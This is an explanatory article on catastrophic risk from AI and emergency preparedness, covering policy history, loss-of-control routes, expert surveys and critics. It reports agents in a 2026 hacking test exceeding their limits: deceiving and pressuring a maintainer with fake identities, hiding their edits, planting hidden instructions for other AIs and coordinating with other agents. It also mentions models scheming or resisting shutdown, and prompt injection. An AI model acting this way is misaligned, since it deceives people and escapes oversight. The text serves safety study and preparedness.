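# Catastrophic risk from AI and the case for a joint human and machine crisis response

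## What the terms mean and where the idea came from

Some researchers and government officials argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a global catastrophe. Some of them also want people and AI systems to prepare together to detect such an event early, contain it and recover from it. This is called AI emergency preparedness. It borrows from pandemic planning, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, where experts also prepare for events whose timing and exact form are unknown. Most of the work dates from 2024 or later, and the United States government did not define "control incident", a central term, until October 2026.

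### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk, such as a supervolcano eruption, is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) count an event as a global catastrophe if it meets at least one of three conditions: governments and companies together cannot control it; it does significant harm across the globe, such as a large and sudden fall in population; or it brings down systems that civilisation depends on.

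Not every list of such risks includes AI systems that escape human control. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and the use of AI in military decisions, but none on this danger.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is an example of the first kind. People could also survive but permanently lose those prospects. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes futures like this, in which AI systems irreversibly marginalize humanity. Beard and colleagues suggest keeping "extinction risk" as a separate term because writers often conflate it with existential risk.

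Lawmakers often set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This is consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. An event of that size could be a national emergency and still fall far short of a global catastrophe.

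### Frontier AI and AI agents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest large models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step supervision. For example, a system that opens a computer program's files, rewrites the code, runs the tests and carries on until they pass is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains a fault in the program is not. The official American description is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and infrastructure protection (CISA). Under this description, an agent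 typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. It may also contain several smaller agents and a program that coordinates them.

By late 2026 developers were training agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA advised them to design security controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The agencies based this advice partly on experience, since NIST's AI centre tests frontier models itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

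The title of the American practices uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Federal agencies have since written "super intelligence", or SI, in their official documents. The full text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses human beings, which the American usage does not imply.

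### Loss of control, control incidents and near-misses

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme on the distinction between those last two cases. People need a plan for regaining control if doing so is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, only defences put in place before the event could have helped.

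Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Accidental loss of control can happen without that intent, for example if many AI systems compete for electricity or money so quickly that they drain the supply before anyone can step in. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that researchers have not settled on one definition, and other frameworks include milder events. The evidence Gruetzemacher cites for concern comes from tests in which models schemed, deceived or resisted shutdown, but loss of control on the scale of the definition remains hypothetical.

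A control incident can be much smaller. It is an event in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that breach its limits. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that carries out financial transactions without authorisation. An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The limits can be implicit too, so an agent may cause a control incident without breaking a written rule.

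NIST, NSA and CISA do not specify how serious an action must be to count as "significant", so two companies could classify the same event differently. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an engineer might discover that a test environment has an open internet connection and close it before any agent uses it. This is a near-miss because the next agent might have found the connection.

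### How a control incident differs from a cyber attack

In a control incident the AI system is the source of the event, whereas a cyber attack targets a computer system or the information on it. An event can be both, because an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions may break into someone else's computers.

The agencies' definition depends on the word "uninstructed". Attackers can plant commands in a web page or document that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that obeys has followed an instruction, though from the wrong person, so the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. They take the same view when someone has deliberately hidden a backdoor in a model.

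| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Yes | No |
| An attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's server without instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An agent moves a robot arm in an unauthorised way, without instruction | Not necessarily | Yes |

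Officials had proposed a different division at a workshop in May 2026, only months before the October definition. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) puts attacks on AI in one category and harm from its misuse or malfunction in another. The second category includes a criminal who uses a model to help make a biological weapon, and a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. Neither is a control incident under the October definition. Anyone who counts AI incidents will therefore reach different totals under the two schemes, and a low count of control incidents would not indicate how much misuse there was.

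### Joint response and the three roles of AI

A joint response is a crisis response in which people and AI systems both have assigned tasks, and people have the authority to decide. For example, when a monitoring model detects an agent sending data to an unfamiliar address, software might suspend the agent and other AI systems might read its logs. The engineer on duty would then decide whether to stop every similar agent in the company.

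The American practices already contain elements of this arrangement. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, people verify the key facts of an incident, models from a different family cross-check those facts, and the organisation's leadership decides whether the risk is acceptable before work resumes.

In a crisis, an AI system can be the cause, a tool that responders use, or a responder that acts with some autonomy. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is a cause. So is a model that a terrorist uses to plan an attack, even though a person directs it. A program that searches network traffic and shows an analyst the suspicious parts is a tool, because the analyst decides what to do next.

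A responder has permission to act. It might search a network for copies of an escaped agent and disable them without asking a person to approve each step. Gruetzemacher lists deploying such "countermeasure AI" among the first measures against a hostile system. An automatic cut-off, like the one that halts stock trading after a steep fall in prices, applies a fixed rule and does not need AI.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, classified AI's possible roles differently for NIST's workshop. AI can be a victim, a deceiver, or a multiplier of either the attacker's or the defender's strength. This list is useful because both sides may have AI, and sometimes only the attacker will. However, it does not distinguish a defender's tool from a defender's autonomous responder, and that difference determines how much access and authority people must hand over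 in advance. If an autonomous responder with wide access exceeded its limits, it would cause a second control incident during the first.

### From global risk to AI emergency plans

Scientists organised against global catastrophe long before anyone planned for AI emergencies. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences that followed with influencing several arms control treaties. University research on a wider range of threats developed much later; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was only ten years old when *The Era of Global Risk* was published.

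In the preface to that book, the astronomer Martin Rees argues that the world would have coped far better with COVID-19 if it had planned more at the international level. He says it had not done so because politicians have little reason to spend effort on a global threat that will probably not arrive while they are in office.

The fear of losing control to machines is older than the computer. Gruetzemacher traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Yet research has focused almost entirely on preventing loss of control, and very little of it covers what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control.

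In July 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined in *AI Emergency Preparedness* whether the US federal government could cope with urgent AI threats to national security. They wrote three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they described how officials might detect and respond to the threat, then looked for gaps.

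In the loss-of-control story, for example, a company under competitive pressure lets a new model automate much of its own research. Some employees are alarmed but do not know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline with trained staff, regular government interviews with AI company employees, auditors inside the companies, a federal AI emergency unit and regular drills. They also point out that the government's National Preparedness Report left out AI-related risk.

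Planners can use a scenario to find gaps such as a missing telephone number, but not to determine how likely the emergency is, and Wasil and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They rely on assumptions that they acknowledge other researchers dispute, such as the claim that AI could greatly speed up AI research. They argue only that the scenarios are plausible enough to justify preparation.

Two months later, the idea gained international backing at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in Venice. IDAIS brings together Chinese and Western scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. In Venice they agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which calls on each state to set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents,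 and on those authorities to draw up a global contingency plan together.

The IDAIS statement, which does not bind any government, also proposed emergency preparedness agreements between states. These would cover model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that trigger an agreed response. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), participants wanted the agreements whatever the timetable because they thought highly capable AI might arrive at any time.

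Next, a Chinese national standards committee published a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. It has four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues describe these steps and the Venice statement as a growing consensus, though the order of events does not prove that one led to another. They also find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and much less with catastrophe.

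Federal work in the United States began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which assigned NIST to bring AI into existing incident response. NIST held its workshop in May 2026 and published the practices with NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) had reported in May that agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had issued advice on the risks of AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence. National Law Review therefore goes too far in calling the October practices the first government effort to advise designers and users on the risks of AI agents. The October document adds a definition of incidents in which the agent itself departs from its instructions, and a procedure for handling them.

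Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, similarly bases its guidance on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It warns that an organisation unable to see what its AI system did may shut down more than it needs to. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 assessment, grades preparedness. Its criteria include whether an emergency plan covers AI and whether anyone has run an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

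The American practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train and test agents. The global contingency plan that IDAIS requested would need agreement between states, which neither the American practices nor the Chinese guide provides.

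## How advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe

Emergency plans for AI are worth making only if AI could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers describe four main routes to one: an attacker uses AI to carry out a biological or cyber attack, people lose control of capable AI agents, institutions gradually come to depend on AI instead of people, or AI triggers a war or speeds one up. Each route below depends on several premises, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to follow. A reader who rejects a premise of one route can still accept the other three.

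The routes can also combine. For example, an agent outside human control might use a biological weapon, or a government at war might deploy agents before testing them properly.

### Misuse for a biological or cyber attack

1. Some people want to kill on a very large scale, or to destroy systems that many people depend on.
2. They have not done so mainly because they lack the skill.
3. AI supplies the missing skill, and developers' safeguards do not stop them from using it.
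4. The attack spreads faster than governments can contain it.

The best evidence on whether AI supplies the skill for a biological attack comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had to find methods and choose materials themselves, with no instruction in how to do the work.

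In the main test, participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, a sequence that resembles how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic code. The virus was a common laboratory tool that does not cause disease. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

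So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. It also tested novices, so its results may not apply to a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. The models date from mid-2025 and often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, which newer models may not do.

Models have since become better at writing laboratory instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, scores the feasibility of their protocols on a ten-point scale. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, protocols in virology and bacteriology passed AISI's threshold of five during 2025, and those in bacteriology were close to nine by 2026. But participants in the trial could already get step-by-step instructions for some tasks, and most still failed to complete the sequence.

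The biological case is therefore weakest on whether someone with the knowledge could do the physical work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. An attacker would also have to release the virus effectively, which the trial did not test.

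Advanced AI could also be used for cyber attacks, which don't require a laboratory. AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete many steps without help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports results for seven models, including on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about six hours. Models did much worse on a simulated industrial control system. Stronger models have been released since, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

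The cyber case has a different weak point, the scale of the damage. To cause a global catastrophe, an attack would have to cut off power, water or payments in many countries and keep them off long enough to kill people. A complete attack on one simulated company does not show this is possible, and no past cyber attack has come close to causing that much damage.

### Loss of control of capable agents

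1. Developers build agents that outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion and research.
2. Some of these agents pursue their goals by means that the developers did not intend and would have forbidden.
3. Such an agent acquires computers, money or human helpers, and people do not stop it in time.
4. It uses them in a way that kills very many people or permanently ends human control.

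Many researchers expect the first of these premises to come true through AI that does AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If each generation of models helped to build the next, capabilities could grow faster than people could test them. The interviewees agreed that this was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier AI companies.

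There is now direct evidence that agents use forbidden means. In July 2026 AISI set agents a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges and ran it 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters and left the internet open so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations on the internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

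A single agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

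The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, although the behaviour had started on 25 July.

It is uncertain how far these results apply elsewhere. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the live internet or to avoid deceiving people, and an error in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Companies do not offer these models to the public in this configuration. AISI also cannot tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during another hacking test.

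These incidents give much less support to the premise that people would fail to stop an agent in time. The agents were trying to solve a test, and ordinary caution stopped them. Nobody has yet seen an agent hold on to computers or money against a determined effort to remove it, so this is the weakest premise in the route. It may become stronger, since AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

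### Gradual loss of human influence

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most of the work that companies, governments and cultural institutions need.
2. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
3. Competition punishes any company or country that keeps people in charge.
4. By the time the harm is obvious, people no longer have the means to reverse it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence without hostile AI or a single dramatic breakthrough. Governments and companies serve people partly because they rely on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A state funded by income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. That reason would be weaker if most of its revenue came from AI companies instead. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder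 to resist losing it in another. People without wages, for instance, have less money to spend on political campaigns or independent media.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sequence of events in which capable AI becomes widely used, its use pushes people out of paid work, and they then cannot afford what they need to survive. Small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, and no single agent or decision causes the outcome.

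The evidence for this route is indirect, mainly economic reasoning and signs that people are already delegating important decisions. David Krueger, who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, says of AI in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), "We are handing over more and more power to it." But this delegation does not yet amount to disempowerment. A bank that lets software approve loans can still change the software, and its customers can still complain to a regulator.

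The weakest premise is that people would let the process run until they could no longer reverse it. They would still have votes, property and courts for much of that time, and mass unemployment would give them a strong reason to use those powers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies a related assumption, that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A political backlash or an economic crisis could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues accept that prevention is possible but think it will take international coordination, extensive regulation and new research.

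An emergency plan is poorly suited to this danger because there may be no clear signal to activate it. *Dimensional Characterization* says much of the remedy lies in how society integrates AI and whether it meets people's economic needs. A separate risk is that a small group could deliberately use AI to take power, which would leave some humans in control.

### War accelerated or triggered by AI

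1. Armed forces use AI to detect attacks, choose targets and advise commanders, partly because they expect their rivals to do so.
2. Decisions then come faster than people can check them.
3. An error or a misunderstanding leads one nuclear-armed state to attack another.
4. The war grows until it does serious harm worldwide.

A false alarm can bring states close to war even without AI. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to assess the report and correctly judged it false. If both sides used AI to respond faster, an officer in his position might have less time, or no part in the decision.

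There is less direct evidence about AI here than for misuse or loss of control. Krueger says that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, such as whom to kill in a war. This supports the premise about adoption but does not show that AI makes nuclear war more likely. Researchers have also found that language models escalate simulated crises, but how a model behaves when playing a president is weak evidence of how a real president would behave.

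The step from faster battlefield decisions to a nuclear attack is the most doubtful. Leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any use of them. Some danger remains, because a president who makes the final decision may still rely on AI for information about what the enemy is doing.

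### From catastrophe to extinction

Even a terrible catastrophe would probably leave survivors. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 830,000 alive.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examined what would have to happen for AI to cause human extinction. They tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, using nuclear war, engineered disease and the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases as cases. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but did not rule it out.

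In their analysis, an AI system would need:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed; and
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain its computers and power supply had died.

Under these conditions, an accident is unlikely to cause extinction. A faulty warning system might start a nuclear war, but it would not then find survivors on remote islands. Each requirement could also take an AI system a long time to meet, which gives people more chances to interfere. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than AI doom.

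In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce existential risks, objects that RAND's analysis makes causing human extinction look harder than it would be. Its argument starts from a world in which AI has already taken control. An AI system in that position could order some people to kill others, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext, and it would have no deadline. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of finding survivors, but it assumes a permanent loss of control, which is the step with the least evidence.

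RAND examined only extinction, whereas existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This distinction matters when reading the surveys, because the best-known survey question combines the two outcomes.

### How likely experts think it is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers put the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

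People often misreport the researchers' median estimate. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes it as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered futures in which people survive but hold no power, so their estimate for extinction alone could be lower.

AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023 to its survey. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less than they used to.

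In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a median of 5% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They warned that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* therefore shows that concern has grown among people who publish in the field, but not that the danger has doubled.

Other surveys question different people or ask about a different event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of an audience at Harvard before it heard a discussion of the subject. In Sweden, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. NDTV Profit reports a survey of 272 AI experts on catastrophes by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament,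 held in 2022 with results published in 2023, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
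| Harvard audience | The same, with "unimpeded" added to the question | Median between 40% and 60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80% | Omni |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
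| Superforecasters in the tournament | The same | Median 0.38% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| International AI experts | Mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030, from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | NDTV Profit |

Some of these differences arise because the estimates cover different events. A severe cyber attack could cause a $100 billion loss without killing anyone, so the 21.5% is not comparable with any of the extinction figures. The same experts gave 16.6% for an AI arms race, but that is also the probability of reaching the lower threshold, not of a nuclear war.

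Similar questions can produce very different forecasts depending on their wording. In the December 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar gap of more than 69 years in an earlier round. People whose answers to similar questions differ this much may not have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

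Estimates of extinction risk also depend on who is asked. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be more worried about it than average. The same problem affects the interviews with current and former employees of frontier AI companies that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. His job gives him unusual access to the evidence, but people who already fear the risk are also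 more likely to take such a job.

Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Specialists give more weight to reasons why AI might be different. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups exchanged arguments for months but did not converge. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so that skill may not extend to forecasts for 2100. Both groups also expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad later than it did, and the superforecasters were further off.

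None of these numbers comes from counting past events. The spread of answers in the AI Impacts survey is as informative as the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political writer Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. For preparedness, it is enough to conclude more narrowly that a large share of researchers do not consider the risk negligible and that nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

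### The case against the risk

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to describing the July incidents as AI going "rogue". OpenAI had told its models to score as highly as possible on a hacking test, reduced their tendency to refuse and given them hacking tools. Common Dreams quotes Khlaaf as saying that people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". On this view, the models did what OpenAI had set them up to do, in an environment it had failed to seal, and calling them rogue obscures a problem of engineering and responsibility.

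Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute accepts much of that description but draws the opposite conclusion. In his account, the model hacked a company because that was the easiest way to do well on an exam. "No one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm," he says. AISI's account of its own incident partly supports both him and Khlaaf. The agent was acting to complete its assigned task, as Khlaaf would expect, but nobody had told it to invent false identities or deceive a maintainer.

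Khlaaf is right that these events are not evidence of malice or of a wish to escape. They can still count as control incidents under the American definition, which depends on what an agent does without instruction, and a badly chosen score can produce that behaviour. The disagreement is over whether the July incidents are bugs that developers can fix, and whether better scores and tighter test environments will always be enough. Fixing each fault after it appears will not be enough if more capable agents keep finding routes that their developers did not foresee.

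Khlaaf also argues that predictions of extinction are unscientific because nobody can prove them wrong. This is a serious objection to the full extinction scenario, and supporters sometimes answer it badly. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, for example, told Scripps News that he finds it very easy to imagine an AI system tricking a person into building and releasing a virus, but that does not make it likely. Researchers can test individual premises, however, and the results could have gone either way. Hong and colleagues did not find that AI made novices several times more successful. AISI's agents went outside the test in at least one of 122 runs.

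Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will mediate what people read and hear. Many researchers in the AI Impacts survey share that priority, with 83% expressing substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Existential risk is therefore not most researchers' first worry, but someone can rank it below misinformation and still give it a probability of 10%.

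The most complete sceptical argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory can invent a capability quickly, but companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

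Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Even a very clever AI system can do great harm only if it gains access to money, weapons or infrastructure, and people usually control that access. They think it unlikely that an organisation would trust a system with something important before it had proved reliable on smaller tasks. A system that pursued its goals with no regard for context would fail early and visibly. Developers could also rely on audits, monitoring and limits on access, even if they had not worked out how to give AI the right values.

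The incidents of 2026 pose one problem for this argument, because agents in a developer's own laboratory may have powerful tools and an internet connection before society adopts them. AISI, an experienced safety organisation, admits that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It therefore gave more capable agents this access without first establishing that they could be trusted with it.

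Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was small and that the institute is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. Engineers also made aircraft and power stations safer by learning from failures. Whether AI follows that pattern depends on small failures coming first and organisations acting on them in time. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that governments invest in resilience, so that society can absorb AI shocks that nobody predicted. That advice holds even for someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero.

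## Why prevention may not be enough, and what a response plan contains

The case for an emergency plan rests on three claims: prevention sometimes fails, people can still limit some of the harm when it does, and a response they only start organising during the crisis will probably come too late.

### The case for preparing

A safeguard that nearly always works can still fail if agents try to get past it often enough. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts to leave a test environment and the attempts are independent. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

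An escape does not have to become a disaster. The UK AI Security Institute's staff could end their July 2026 incident quickly because they controlled the computers and had the authority to switch them off.

Without those arrangements, a good alarm may achieve little. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hypothetical exercise in which a security team notices an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account. The service's manager wants to know what else would stop working. The warning sent to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs to act.

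*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies and regulators have done much less work on responding to failures of prevention than on prevention itself. Frontier developers' safety policies typically state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them, such as withholding it from the public. They do not explain how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and regulators would act together if those measures failed. For example, they contain no agreed response to a model that copies itself out of a company but then fails to improve itself.

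Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company that slows its work or keeps staff on standby pays the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also prefer to stay vague about their intentions, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later. Mengesha bases this argument on existing policies and research and does not measure how much anyone spends. The argument came out seven months before the American practices filled part of the gap.

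Other dangerous fields settled some of these questions in advance. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents. But those fields built trust over decades of practice, and Mengesha doubts that there will be as much time with AI. The paper therefore proposes a public register in which each organisation files its planned response to a set of scenarios, so that others can find gaps and conflicts before an emergency.

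### How fast a response must be

A response can prevent irreversible harm only if:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible*

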